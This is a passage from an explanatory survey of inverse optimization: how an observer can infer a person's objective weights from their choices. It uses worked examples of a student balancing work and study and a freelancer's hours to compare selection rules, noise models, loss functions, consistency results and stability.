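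Meeting these limits does not guarantee identifiability. Jin and colleagues give an exact test. For each observed action, they find all the weights for which some continuation would complete an optimal plan. The weights are identifiable exactly when these sets have only one point in common. This condition nearly restates the definition of identifiability, but it leads to a usable procedure, which treats the unseen continuations as extra unknowns in a system of polynomial equations. If only finitely many weights fit, a computer can list them.

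The formula Ms + c also shows which new observations are redundant. If two objectives give the same first action in two different states, they give the same one everywhere on the line through those states. If they agree in three states that don't lie on a line, they agree on the whole plane through them, and the pattern continues in higher dimensions. Every compatible objective therefore predicts the first action correctly on the line or plane through the observed states, so a new state there can't narrow the compatible set. Observing n + 1 states in general position provides all the available information. Away from the line or plane, the prediction error is at most the distance to it multiplied by the size of the difference between the compatible objective's matrix M and the true objective's.

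An observer can predict perfectly even when the objective cannot be identified. If the observer knows the quadratic terms but not the linear ones, a single observation reveals c, and therefore the first action in every state. But there are n + m unknown linear weights and only m equations, so further observations will never determine all the weights.

This guarantee depends on the planning horizon staying the same. In a simulation, Jin and colleagues observed eight exact actions of a planner who looked ten steps ahead, with n = 2, m = 1 and no linear terms. The unknown cost matrix had three independent entries, one more than the maximum of mn = 2, so the observations could not identify it. They used the estimated objective to predict the actions of a planner who looked only four or two steps ahead. Over 1,000 new states, the mean error was 0.16 for four steps and 0.38 for two, compared with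 0.70 and 1.86 when they reused the old relationship between states and actions. An objective that is only partly right can therefore predict actions better than a copy of the old behaviour, at least when the observer knows how the planning has changed.

### When the observer cannot choose the situations

Most records come from situations that the observer did not design, and these may cover only a narrow range of trade-offs. Suppose preparation never takes more than 15 minutes per paid hour, so that k is always between 1 and 1.25. The student with θ = (3, 2) will work every day, and we can learn only that θ2/θ1 is between 0 and 0.8. That is enough to predict the student's choices on similar days, but not on the first Saturday when k = 2.

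If an observer has too few situations for one person and combines records from several people, the intersection is meaningful only if they all have the same objective. Suppose we mistake the students with θ = (3, 2) and θ = (5, 1) for one person. Both choose (6, 4) on weekdays, but on Saturdays the first chooses (0, 10) and the second chooses (4, 2). The only ratio that fits all of these choices is 1/2, so the data appear to identify the objective perfectly, even though the true ratios are 2/3 and 1/5.

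*Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) studies an observer who relies on an estimate of the person's objective while the situations keep changing. In each round, the observer sees a new set of options, recommends the one that looks best under the current estimate, and then sees what the person chooses. The regret is the total value, under the true θ, that the person would have lost by following the recommendations. If the person chooses x when the recommendation was y, the true θ must satisfy θᵀ(x − y) ≥ 0. The estimate ranked y at least as high as x, so this inequality rules out the estimate unless it ranked them equally. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (2026) uses these inequalities to turn the problem into a game in which each mistake rules out some of the possible objectives.

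The 2025 bound on regret was proportional to d ln T, where d is the number of values in θ and T is now the number of rounds. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) removed the dependence on T. If θ and all the options are vectors of length at most 1, the expected regret is at most a constant times √d, however many rounds there are and whatever options appear. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

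The observer's regret can be bounded even if the observer never finds θ. If every day is an ordinary weekday, recommending (6, 4) causes no regret, and the range of θ2/θ1 remains [0, 1]. After a thousand such days, the observer could still recommend (4, 2) on the first Saturday to a student with θ = (3, 2), who would do better to study all day.

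## What can be concluded when many objectives still fit?

If the working student chooses (6, 4) on weekdays and studies all day on Saturdays, θ1/θ2 is between 1 and 2, so a paid hour is worth between one and two hours of study to them. This range is enough to predict some of their choices in a new job where each paid hour means giving up k hours of study, because they will work only if θ1/θ2 is above k.

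If the student can study for half of each shift at a reception desk job, then k = 0.5, and every compatible objective predicts that the student will take the job. If each paid hour of a job needs an hour and a half of preparation, then k = 2.5, and they all predict that the student will study instead. Their predictions differ only when k is between 1 and 2. To say anything about a job with k = 1.5, the observer has to choose one of the compatible objectives or look for a conclusion that holds under all of them.

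### Staying close to a prior guess

The oldest selection rule picks the compatible objective closest to a guess made in advance. If the guess is (3, 1), its ratio of 3 is too high, so the rule picks (2.8, 1.4), the nearest compatible objective in straight-line distance, which has a ratio of 2. For any guess with positive values, the rule picks an objective with a ratio of 2 if the guess's ratio is above 2, and a ratio of 1 if it is below 1. The rule leaves a compatible guess unchanged.

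The compatible set is convex, so if it contains the true θ, moving from the guess to the nearest point of the set never increases the distance to the true θ. If the student's true objective is (3, 2), this correction reduces the error from 1 to about 0.63. However, a bad guess can still give a bad estimate. A corrected guess also lies on the edge of the set, where the model predicts a tie. A student with a ratio of exactly 2 would have been indifferent between working and studying on Saturday.

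### The circumcenter

Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021), in *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, select an objective according to how much a person could lose by following recommendations based on it. Suppose the true θ and the estimate both have length 1, and any two options are at most a distance of 1 apart. If the person would have chosen x but the analyst recommends y, the loss is θᵀ(x − y). Since y is best under the estimate, the angle between x − y and the estimate can't be less than 90°. Let φ be the angle between the estimate and θ. If φ is below 90°, the loss is at most sin φ, which it reaches when x − y has length 1, is perpendicular to the estimate and leans as far as possible towards θ. If φ is 90° or more, x − y can point in the same direction as θ, and the loss can reach 1.

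To limit the worst loss, the analyst should therefore pick the direction that minimizes the largest angle to any compatible objective. This direction is the circumcenter, the axis of the narrowest circular cone that contains the compatible set. If that cone has a half-angle α below 90°, the loss from optimizing for the circumcenter is at most sin α in any new situation, however different it is from the earlier ones. Besbes and colleagues also prove that for every α there are compatible sets for which no rule can guarantee a smaller loss. They assume that the observed decisions are noiseless and the person's objective never changes.

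In the student's case, the edges of the compatible set are the directions (1, 1) and (2, 1), which are 18.4° apart. The circumcenter lies halfway between them, with α = 9.2° and a ratio of about 1.39. The worst loss is 0.16 times the length of θ times the greatest distance between options. Suppose that θ = (3, 2), k = 1.45 and the employer offers four hours. An analyst who uses the circumcenter would recommend studying all day, which is worth 20 to the student, while four hours of work and 4.2 of study would be worth 20.4. An analyst who chose the edge with a ratio of 2 could make a worse mistake. At k = 1.95, they would recommend four hours of work, which leaves 2.2 for study and is worth only 16.4, compared with 20 for studying all day.

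The circumcenter depends on the units of measurement because angles do. If the analyst measures work in hours but study in minutes, the same calculation gives a ratio of 1.33 after converting back to hours. For a job with k = 1.35, the two choices of units lead to opposite recommendations. The theorem holds for both, but the distance between options means something different in each.

The guarantee covers one new decision. Besbes and colleagues show that if the analyst recalculates the circumcenter as new choices come in, the total loss can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. With three or more activities, the circumcenter can lie on the edge of the compatible set. A choice between two options can then cause the person a substantial loss while ruling out only a tiny part of the set, and this can happen repeatedly. Besbes and colleagues instead enclose the set in an elliptical cone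 and use the cone's axis, so that every mistake that causes a large loss removes a substantial part of the cone. The total loss then grows only with ln T.

*Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, which improved this bound, also covers the case where the person sometimes makes mistakes. If the person's total loss from these mistakes over T rounds is Δ, and θ has d values, the regret is at most of order d ln T + √(Δ d ln T).

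### The incenter

Recording errors can also distort the compatible set. Each side of the set comes from comparing an observed decision with an alternative the person rejected, so an error in the record can tilt that side and exclude the true objective or the estimate. In *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, Scroccaro, Atasoy and Esfahani (2025) propose the incenter, the direction at the greatest angle from the set's boundary, which is also the axis of the widest circular cone that fits inside the set. They show that the smallest error in a single comparison that could exclude the incenter is larger than the smallest that could exclude any other compatible objective.

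With two activities, the incenter and the circumcenter are the same, but with three they can differ. A flat slice through a narrow compatible cone is then a small polygon. Suppose it is a right triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5. The circumcenter, the centre of the smallest circle around the triangle, lies on the longest side, so it has no margin for error on that side. Its largest possible error is 2.5, the circle's radius. The incenter, the centre of the largest circle inside the triangle, has a margin of 1 on every side, but its largest possible error is 3.16, the distance to the farthest corner.

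The incenter's guarantee concerns errors in the data, but we can also bound the loss from using it. Every compatible objective is within α of the circumcenter, so any two are at most 2α apart. If 2α is below 90°, recommendations based on any compatible objective, including the incenter, lose at most sin 2α. For the student, this bound is 0.32, twice the bound for the circumcenter.

The incenter is also easier to compute than the circumcenter. The analyst looks for the shortest θ such that θᵀ(x − y) is at least the length of x − y for every observed decision x and alternative y, which is a convex problem. For the circumcenter, Scroccaro and colleagues prove that even finding the largest angle between a candidate and any member of the compatible set is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The analyst can also replace "shortest" with "closest to a prior guess",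 which keeps the estimate near the guess but away from the edges of the compatible set.

Scroccaro and colleagues compared the methods on simulated yes-or-no choices about six items, with up to 100 observed decisions. The incenter was closer to the true objective than the circumcenter and led to better decisions. The full set of calculations took 98 seconds for the incenter and 1,323 for the circumcenter. Because they drew the true objectives at random, the experiment measured typical performance, so its results don't contradict the circumcenter's worst-case guarantee.

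### What comes from the data and what from the rule

The student's two choices lead to a different estimate under each of these rules.

| Selection rule | Selected θ1/θ2 |
|---|---|
| Closest to a guess of (3, 1) | 2 |
| Closest to a guess of (1, 3) | 1 |
| Circumcenter or incenter, all times in hours | 1.39 |
| Circumcenter or incenter, study in minutes | 1.33 |

All four estimates fit both choices. The data provide the range from 1 to 2, and the rule provides the particular number.

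We can test a claim about what the student wants by checking whether it holds for every compatible objective. "A paid hour is worth no more than two hours of study to this student" passes. "The student values paid work 39% more than study" fails, because 10% and 90% fit the choices equally well. "The student would accept a job with k = 1.3" also fails, although the circumcenter predicts it.

A guarantee of small worst-case loss is a good reason to act on a ratio of 1.39, but it doesn't make 1.39 any more likely to be the student's own ratio. A prior guess can be evidence if it comes from something like an interview with the student, but then the support comes from the interview, and the observed choices are only consistent with the guess. Even the range from 1 to 2 depends on assuming a linear objective and knowing the constraints.

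### Reporting the range of conclusions

The analyst can calculate the answer to a practical question under every compatible objective and report the range, without choosing one objective. *Deciding When to Decide* does this for decisions that stay in place while conditions change, by checking whether the loss from keeping the old decision exceeds some tolerance. The decision is still adequate if the largest loss in the range is within the tolerance, and it needs to change if even the smallest loss exceeds it. Otherwise, the data are not enough to determine whether it needs to change.

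Suppose the student has a standing plan to study all day, and an employer offers up to four hours of work. By keeping the plan, the student loses 4(θ1 − kθ2), or nothing if that is negative. We can set θ2 = 1 to measure the loss in hours of study, and allow a loss of up to one hour.

| Study hours lost per paid hour (k) | Smallest loss | Largest loss | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | Change the plan |
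| 1.5 | 0 | 2 | Undetermined |
| 1.8 | 0 | 0.8 | Keep the plan |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | Keep the plan |

At k = 1.8, the best schedule depends on which of the compatible objectives the student has, but the plan is good enough under all of them. At k = 1.5, the observer needs more evidence of the student's preferences, such as another informative choice. More information about the job wouldn't help, because the observer already knows k exactly.

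In a simulated example from the paper, with six possible decisions and three unknown weights, the observed decision is compatible with 40.6% of the possible weights. When conditions become more variable but keep the same averages, the loss is zero under every compatible objective. When the cost of the chosen option rises by 25%, the loss is between 0 and 0.088, so the conclusion is undetermined because the loss could be above or below the tolerance of 0.005. When the cost rises by 95%, the range is wider, from 0.084 to 0.335, but the conclusion is definite because the whole range is above the tolerance.

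### Acting on a set of objectives

Someone recommending a decision can also choose one that does reasonably well under a whole set of objectives. Lin, Delage and Chan (2024), in *Conformal Inverse Optimization*, develop this approach for records from many people who each perceive the same true objective differently and imperfectly.

A single estimate can fit every recorded decision and still lead to poor recommendations, as in this example adapted from a minimization problem in the literature. Shoppers need ten litres of paint and can buy one-litre tins, a ten-litre drum, or a mixture of the two. A tin and a drum cost the same, 0.71 each, but shoppers misjudge the costs. Those who think a drum costs more than ten times as much as a tin buy ten tins, and the others buy a drum. If the records include both kinds of purchase, the analyst can fit them all perfectly by estimating that a drum costs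 exactly ten times as much as a tin. Under this estimate, every mixture that adds up to ten litres is equally good. If the analyst recommends one of them at random, the shopper pays 3.18 more than necessary on average. With a hundred-litre drum and a need for a hundred litres, the average excess is 35.

Lin and colleagues instead put a cone of objectives around the estimate and recommend the decision with the best worst-case value over that cone. To set the cone's width, they hold back some of the records and measure, for each one, the smallest angle from the estimate to an objective that makes the recorded decision optimal. They then widen the cone until it includes such an objective for a chosen share of these records, such as 90%. If the next person comes from the same population, the cone has at least a 90% chance of containing some objective that makes that person's decision optimal.

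That objective need not be the person's own or the true one. In the paint example, the estimate at the centre makes both kinds of purchase optimal, so this procedure would give a cone of zero width. That cone would satisfy the guarantee even though the true objective is 39° away. Lin and colleagues prove that, with enough records, any half-angle strictly between 0° and 90° eliminates the excess cost in this example. The analyst would have to choose that angle by some other means, because this procedure would set it to zero.

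They also prove limits on the loss under both the true objective and people's own perceptions, provided the cone reaches every possible decision. These limits weaken as the cone widens, and the limit under the true objective also weakens as people's average perception moves further from the truth.

In simulations with 1,000 people, the method reduced the true loss by 20–30% for choosing routes and 40–57% for packing a knapsack, compared with using a single estimate. It reduced the loss as people perceived it by 15–23% for routes and 14–20% for the knapsack. With only 160 records, it didn't improve the choice of routes, because there were too few to both estimate the objective and set the width of the cone.

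## Do estimates reach the true objective when the decisions are noisy?

An analyst can estimate the wrong objective from unlimited records of a person's decisions, even when those records contain enough information to find the right one. Whether this happens depends on where the noise comes from and how the analyst measures misfit.

### Noise in the decision and noise in the objective

*Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi, 2026) distinguishes two ways noise can enter. Decision-space noise enters after the person has optimized. For example, a student with θ = (3, 2) works six hours and studies for four every weekday but records the hours carelessly, so the diary entries scatter around (6, 4).

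Objective-space noise is random variation in a person's objective before they optimize it. Suppose the diary is accurate but the student's interest in the course varies, and on one day in ten an hour of study is worth more to them than an hour of work. On those days they study for ten hours.

The two kinds of noise produce different records. A carelessly kept diary can show 5.5 hours of work and 4 of study, which leaves half an hour unused, or 6.5 hours of work, which the employer doesn't allow. An accurate diary of a student whose interest varies contains only (6, 4) and (0, 10), because each schedule is the best one under that day's objective. As the number of days grows, the average entry approaches (6, 4) in the careless diary and (5.4, 4.6), a schedule the student never follows, in the accurate one.

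### Ways to measure misfit

The distance loss is the distance from the recorded decision to the nearest decision that is optimal under θ, and the suboptimality loss is how far the recorded decision's value falls below the best achievable value. The survey by Chan and colleagues also describes a relative version, which divides the suboptimality loss by the best achievable value, so rescaling θ doesn't change it. For the diary entry (5.5, 4) and θ = (3, 2), the relative loss is 1.5/26, or about 6%.

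Near a tie, a small change in the objective can change the distance much more than the suboptimality loss. If an hour of study is worth slightly less than an hour of work, the best schedule is (6, 4), which is 0.5 from the diary entry. If study is worth slightly more, the best schedule is (0, 10), which is 8.1 away. The suboptimality loss hardly changes, because the two schedules are worth almost the same.

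Other losses measure how badly the recorded decision violates the conditions for optimality. Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd (2011), in *Imputing a Convex Objective Function*, use the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which for a linear objective are dual feasibility and complementary slackness. The analyst chooses non-negative multipliers that minimize the sum of squared violations. With multipliers of 2 and 1, the diary entry satisfies dual feasibility exactly but violates complementary slackness by 2 × 0.5 = 1 for the ten-hour day and by 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for the employer's limit, so the sum of squares is 1.25. Slightly smaller multipliers reduce it to 1.14.

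Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis (2013), in *Data-Driven Estimation in Equilibrium Using Inverse Optimization*, base their loss on a variational inequality. If f is a smooth concave objective with gradient ∇f, a feasible decision x is optimal exactly when ∇f(x)ᵀ(y − x) ≤ 0 for every feasible y, which means that no move toward another feasible decision initially increases f. The loss is the largest value of ∇f(x)ᵀ(y − x) over all feasible y, where x is the recorded decision. For a linear objective, it equals the suboptimality loss. They developed it for traffic and for games, where each person's best choice depends on what the others do.

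Both losses are easy to minimize when the objective is a weighted sum of known functions, because the analyst can plug in the recorded decisions as fixed numbers and solve a convex problem for the weights. However, this treats each noisy record as the decision the person actually made.

### How noise shrinks an estimate

Suppose a freelancer earns u for each full day's worth of work and finds long hours increasingly tiring. They choose the amount of work x that minimizes fatigue minus pay, ½θx² − ux. The slope θx − u is zero at the best choice, so x = u/θ. The true θ is 1, so x = u, and the mean of u² is 1. The freelancer records x in a diary with an error w, so the recorded amount is y = u + w. The error is independent of u and has mean zero and variance 0.25.

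Nothing limits the freelancer's choice, so the violation of optimality is simply the slope at the recorded decision, θy − u. We can rewrite this as (θ − 1)u + θw. With unlimited data, an analyst who minimizes the average squared violation is minimizing

(θ − 1)² + 0.25θ².

The derivative, 2(θ − 1) + 0.5θ, is zero at θ = 0.8. An analyst who minimizes the average squared distance between y and the predicted decision u/θ is instead minimizing

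(1 − 1/θ)² + 0.25,

which is smallest at the true value, θ = 1.

The estimate is too small because the slope multiplies the error in the measured decision by θ, so a smaller θ reduces the misfit. In the distance loss, the error adds 0.25 whatever θ is, so shrinking θ does not reduce its contribution. Statisticians call this shrinkage "attenuation", and it also occurs in ordinary regression when the explanatory variable contains errors. The true value is multiplied by the ratio of the mean square of the true decisions to that of the recorded ones, here 1/1.25. More data of the same quality would not correct the estimate and would only make the analyst more confident of 0.8.

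Under the suboptimality loss, the estimate falls in between, converging to √0.8, or about 0.89. The value given up is θ/2 times the squared distance, which again favours a small θ.

### Noise at a limit

Aswani and colleagues prove that, in general, neither the KKT loss nor the variational-inequality loss gives a consistent estimator, meaning one that converges to the true value as observations accumulate. In their counterexample, a person minimizes x² − (θ + u)x with x between 0 and 10, and the true θ is 10. Half the time u = 0 and the best choice is 5. The rest of the time u = 20, and the person would prefer 15 but has to stop at 10. The recorded choice is one unit too high or one unit too low, with equal probability. The analyst knows only that θ is between 0 and 10.

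With unlimited data, the variational-inequality estimate converges to 9.84 and the KKT estimate to 6.59, while minimizing distance gives 10.

When the person is at the limit, the multiplier on it is 10, because they would gain a lot by going further. But a record of 9 implies one unit of room, and a constraint with room should have a multiplier of zero. The analyst can reduce this apparent violation by lowering θ, which implies that the person is less eager to reach the limit. For any θ above 2, the variational-inequality loss is θ + 2 for a record of 9 and zero for a record of 11, so the two errors don't cancel. If u were always 0, this estimate would converge to 10.

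A counterexample can't show that these methods always fail. The size of the bias depends on how noisy the records are and how often limits bind. If the records are exact, both losses are zero at the true θ.

### Why minimizing distance works

Aswani and colleagues prove that, under decision-space noise, minimizing the average squared distance gives a consistent estimator if the parameter is identifiable. They also assume a convex forward problem, a bounded feasible set with a non-empty interior, and a closed and bounded set of candidate parameters.

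The main step of the proof is short. Let x(θ) be the best decision under θ, let θ₀ be the true parameter, and let the record be y = x(θ₀) + w. The error has mean zero and is independent of the situation, so the cross terms vanish and

E‖y − x(θ)‖² = E‖x(θ₀) − x(θ)‖² + E‖w‖².

The second term is the same for every θ. The first is zero at θ₀, and identifiability makes it positive everywhere else.

This argument requires errors that average to zero. Aswani and colleagues list both faulty measurement and imperfect choices as sources of noise, but errors from imperfect choices may not average to zero. A student whose best choice is to work right up to the employer's limit, and who respects that limit, can err only downwards. A time sheet capped at six hours creates the same problem in measurement.

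### Accurate predictions and accurate parameters

Parameter consistency means that the estimate converges to the true parameter θ₀. Prediction consistency, or risk consistency, means that the expected squared prediction error converges to the lowest level that any θ in the assumed family can achieve. Risk consistency can hold even when the assumed family is wrong and no true θ exists, or when several values of θ predict equally well.

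Aswani and colleagues prove that minimizing distance gives consistent predictions if the objective is strictly convex (or strictly concave, when maximizing). For linear objectives, they prove a weaker result that counts every decision within a small tolerance of the best as a prediction. Linear objectives are harder because a small change in the estimate of θ can change the predicted decision a lot. Suppose a student's true schedule is always (3, 7), which fits θ = (1, 1). An estimate of (1, 0.999) predicts (6, 4) and an estimate of (0.999, 1) predicts (0, 10), and both are more than four hours away from (3, 7).

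Bertsimas and colleagues want to predict behaviour and don't claim that the fitted model reflects how people decide. They use an earlier theorem showing that a small loss implies an accurate prediction. If the objective curves at a rate of at least γ everywhere, a recorded decision with a loss of ε lies within √(ε/γ) of the predicted decision. But noise prevents ε from shrinking to zero as data accumulate, so the theorem can't guarantee that predictions become exact. In the freelancer's case, an estimate of 0.8 predicts 1.25 days of work at a pay of 1, but the freelancer actually works one day.

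### The price of consistency

Minimizing distance is much harder than minimizing the violation of a condition. The analyst has to find θ and the person's true decisions together, instead of treating the recorded decisions as fixed, and each true decision must solve its own optimization problem. Aswani and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard. Without noise, the simpler methods can solve the inverse problem efficiently.

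The proof uses a simple forward problem. A situation consists of three labels i, j and k, and the person's best choice is the product aᵢbⱼcₖ of three unknown numbers. Minimizing squared distance means finding the products that best approximate a three-way table of recorded choices, which other researchers had already proved is NP-hard. This result concerns the worst case, and some cases are easy. If the best choice is x = θ + u, for example, the estimate is the average of y − u.

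Because the distance loss jumps, a search can also come very close to a good θ and still miss it. Aswani and colleagues remove the jumps by no longer requiring the fitted decisions to be exactly optimal. For a linear objective, the multipliers λ give an upper bound, bᵀλ, on the value of every feasible decision. For the student with θ = (3, 2), this bound is 26. The smoothed version accepts any decision whose value is within ε of the bound and that exceeds each constraint by at most ε.

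If θ = (1, 1.01), the student's best schedule is (0, 10), worth 10.1, but (6, 4) is worth 10.04. If we accept any schedule worth within ε = 0.1 of the best, (6, 4) is acceptable, and the distance from the diary entry (5.5, 4) to the nearest acceptable schedule no longer jumps to 8.1. For a fixed θ, finding the nearest acceptable decision is a convex problem. As ε shrinks to zero, the estimates approach those of the original problem.

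This leads to two algorithms. The enumeration algorithm places a grid over the possible values of θ, solves the convex problem at each grid point and keeps the best point. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With a hundred values for each, two parameters require 10,000 grid points and four require 100 million, so Aswani and colleagues recommend the method for at most four or five parameters.

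The semiparametric algorithm first averages the recorded decisions from similar situations, giving more weight to the closest ones, and then finds the θ that minimizes the suboptimality of these averages. Suppose the freelancer's pay is always 1 and the diary shows 0.5 or 1.5 days of work, equally often. The average is 1, and the slope θ × 1 − 1 is zero at θ = 1, so the estimate is 1. Averaging removes most of the error that would otherwise shrink the estimate. This algorithm can handle many parameters, but it converges more slowly. It also requires known constraints, a strictly convex objective that is linear in θ, and enough records from similar situations.

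### What the simulations found

Aswani and colleagues compared the enumeration algorithm with the two simpler methods on problems with one unknown parameter. The table gives the average error in the estimate over 100 repetitions, with a noise variance of 1.

| Forward problem (minimization) | Observations | Distance | KKT conditions | Variational inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, true θ = 1 | 10 | 0.262 | 0.869 | 0.555 |
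| Linear, true θ = 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.817 | 0.478 |
| Quadratic, true θ = 0.5 | 10 | 0.458 | 0.507 | 0.949 |
| Quadratic, true θ = 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.296 |

The simpler methods did worse on the linear problem, where the best decision is almost always at a limit. In the quadratic problem, the best decision is often inside the limits, and with 1,000 observations the KKT estimate was off by only 0.024.

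The near-zero error on the linear problem is partly due to the set-up. The person chooses x to minimize (θ + u)x, where x and u are both between −1 and 1. If θ is 1 or more, the best choice is always x = −1, so the algorithm could identify θ = 1 only because the researchers restricted θ to values between −1 and 1. In a further test, they drew the true θ at random from that range, and with 1,000 observations the distance estimates were still close to the true values.

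The semiparametric algorithm also did well on larger problems. With 100 parameters and 1,000 observations, the straight-line distance between the estimated and true θ was 2.7, compared with 8.2 for the variational-inequality method and 17.8 for the KKT method.

To test predictions under a wrong model, the researchers generated decisions from an objective with a different curvature from the one they fitted. As the number of observations rose from 10 to 1,000, the prediction error beyond the unavoidable noise fell from 0.022 to 0.002 when they minimized distance, from 0.025 to 0.004 when they used the variational inequality, and from 0.017 to 0.013 when they used the KKT conditions.

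Consistency only describes what happens as the sample grows, so a biased method can predict better in small samples. In one ten-parameter test, the decisions followed a square-root rule rather than any objective in the fitted family. With 10 observations, the semiparametric algorithm had the largest prediction error, 0.42, compared with 0.36 for the KKT method and 0.35 for the variational inequality method. With 1,000 observations, it had the smallest, 0.07, compared with 0.52 for the KKT method and 0.26 for the variational inequality method.

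### Which loss suits which noise

Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi pair the distance loss with decision-space noise and the suboptimality loss with objective-space noise. The consistency theorem supports the first pairing. The second pairing is reasonable because both the noise and the loss concern the objective, but it doesn't guarantee a correct estimate.

Suppose the freelancer keeps an accurate diary and always earns 1, but tires more easily on some days than others. On half the days θ is 0.5 and they do two days' worth of work, and on the other half θ is 1.5 and they do two thirds of a day's worth. The average θ is 1. With unlimited data, minimizing squared distance gives 0.75, minimizing suboptimality gives 0.67 and minimizing the squared slope gives 0.6. None of these estimates equals the average, because the amount of work is proportional to 1/θ rather than θ. But since the diary is accurate,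 we can calculate each day's θ as u/x, which gives 0.5 and 1.5, and average these to get 1.

For objective-space noise, Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi solve a separate inverse problem for each decision and then estimate the centre of the resulting objectives. For decision-space noise, they draw many candidate values of θ, solve the forward problem for each, and compare the predicted decisions with the recorded ones. Both methods produce a posterior distribution, which describes how probable each θ is given the data and a prior.

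In the simulations, regions designed to contain the true θ 95% of the time did so in 93–99% of runs. With linear constraints, 20 variables and decision-space noise, the typical angular spread of the posterior fell from 43° with 50 observations to 3° with 1,000. With a curved constraint, the spread was only 11° with 50 observations, because each point on a smoothly curved boundary is optimal for only one direction of θ.

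When a decision lies at a corner of the feasible region, many objectives fit it, and the method for objective-space noise must select one. These selections produce an approximate posterior, but the theorem that the posterior concentrates on the true θ applies only to the exact one.

### When the parameter is not identified

Both consistency theorems assume identifiability, but a carelessly kept diary of ordinary weekdays doesn't identify θ2/θ1. Every ratio strictly between 0 and 1 predicts (6, 4), so all of them have the same expected squared distance from the entries, equal to the variance of the diary errors.

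The simulations by Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi show the same thing. Under decision-space noise and linear constraints, with a uniform prior, the posterior is flat across each set of objectives that predict the same decisions. More data can raise or lower the posterior over a whole set, but it stays flat within the set. Objective-space noise is different because the share of days on which the student chooses each schedule then depends on θ.

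## How much can small errors in the data change the answer?

A tiny error in a record can turn an estimated linear objective through a right angle.

Suppose a person chooses two quantities, each between 0 and 1, so the feasible set is a unit square. If we record the choice as (0.90, 0.91), the nearest side is the top one, 0.09 away, and the estimate is θ = (0, 1), the objective that makes that whole side optimal. This implies that the person cares only about the second quantity. If we record (0.91, 0.90) instead, a change of only 0.01 in each quantity, the right side is nearest and the estimate becomes θ = (1, 0), which implies that the person cares only about the first.

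### Why the best fit is a row of the constraint matrix

Both estimates are normals of constraints, or rows of the matrix A. Babier and colleagues prove that, in a fixed linear problem, some row always fits the data at least as well as any other objective under the distance loss. This is because any decision that is optimal under a positive combination of rows is also optimal under each of those rows alone. In the square, for example, θ = (1, 1) makes only the corner optimal, and the corner is 0.13 from the record. The objective (0, 1) makes the whole top side optimal, including the corner, so it can't fit worse.

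The suboptimality loss gives the same result when the records are feasible. For the record (0.90, 0.91) and non-negative θ, the loss is 0.10θ1 + 0.09θ2. Once we fix the scale of θ, the loss is smallest when all the weight is on the constraint with the least room left. With many feasible records, the analyst can replace them with their average, but all the weight still goes on one constraint.

Infeasible records can behave differently under this loss. The record (1.1, 0.9) is outside the square, but under θ = (1, 1) it has a value of 2, the same as the best feasible decision. An analyst who minimizes the absolute difference in value would therefore find that this θ, which combines two rows, fits perfectly.

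More data may not settle which constraint a method selects. If the true decision is the corner and the errors are equally large in both quantities, the top and right sides fit equally well on average, so the choice between them depends on chance at any sample size. In the linear simulations by Ahmadi and colleagues, two related methods given the same records selected the same constraint in at most 20% of problems.

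Both (0, 1) and (1, 0) are compatible with the corner, so each belongs in its cone. But an analyst can go wrong by treating one of them as the person's own objective or using it to predict. Under (0, 1), for example, the top left corner, which is 0.90 away from the record, is as good as the top right one.

### Allowing for outliers

Shahmoradi and Lee (2019), in *Quantile Inverse Optimization*, measure two kinds of stability separately. Inverse stability is the smallest change in the data that makes a method lose every objective it originally returned. Forward stability concerns the greatest distance between the data and a decision that is optimal under the estimated objective. Improving one can worsen the other. For example, the zero objective remains a solution however the data change, but it makes every feasible decision optimal, including those far from the data.

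The example uses a square with sides of 2.5 and four records: (2, 2.3), (2.2, 2.3), (2.2, 2) and (2, 2). The distance is the larger of the differences in the two quantities.

| Data | Total distance to top side | Total distance to right side | Estimated θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original four records | 1.4 | 1.6 | (0, 1) |
| Two records moved by 0.1 in each quantity | 1.6 | 1.4 | (1, 0) |
| Original records plus an outlier at (2.2, 0.3) | 3.6 | 1.9 | (1, 0) |

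Their remedy is to accept every objective under which at least a share q of the records lies within a tolerance τ of an optimal decision. With q = 0.5 and τ = 0.3, the method accepts both (0, 1) and (1, 0), before and after the two records move. With the outlier, three of the five records must fit, and the method drops (0, 1) but keeps (1, 0).

A looser tolerance can also improve the predictions. With τ = 0.5, the top right corner is close enough to all four original records, so the method accepts every non-negative combination of the two rows. If the analyst picks a combination with two positive values, such as (1, 1), that corner is the only optimal decision. Shahmoradi and Lee prove more generally that when there are as many accepted constraints as variables and they meet at a corner within τ of the records kept, any strictly positive combination of their normals makes that corner the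 only optimal decision.

They also give a lower bound on inverse stability. With q = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, the four records would have to move by a total of at least 0.3 before the method lost all its original objectives. If every record had to fit, the bound would be zero, because some records are already exactly 0.5 from each side.

Lowering q never reduces inverse stability, but it lets the analyst ignore more records, some of which may not be errors. If the working student prefers to study all day on one day in ten, an analyst who sets q = 0.9 could discard the days that show how the student's objective varies. The method is also computationally demanding, since finding the largest set of accepted constraints is NP-hard.

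### Fitting a corner and reporting its cone

Gupta and Zhang avoid choosing between sides by fitting only corners. The nearest corner to both (0.90, 0.91) and (0.91, 0.90) is (1, 1), and they report its whole cone, which contains every θ with non-negative values. The answer can still change abruptly, but only if an error moves the record closer to another corner. That takes a large error in a unit square, but may take only a small one in a feasible set with two corners close together.

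Ahmadi and colleagues' pooled estimator fits one optimal decision, z, to all K noisy records of a single decision, whereas standard methods fit a separate one to each record. Under squared loss, the estimate depends only on the average of the records. For a linear problem, z is the point on the boundary of the feasible set nearest to that average.

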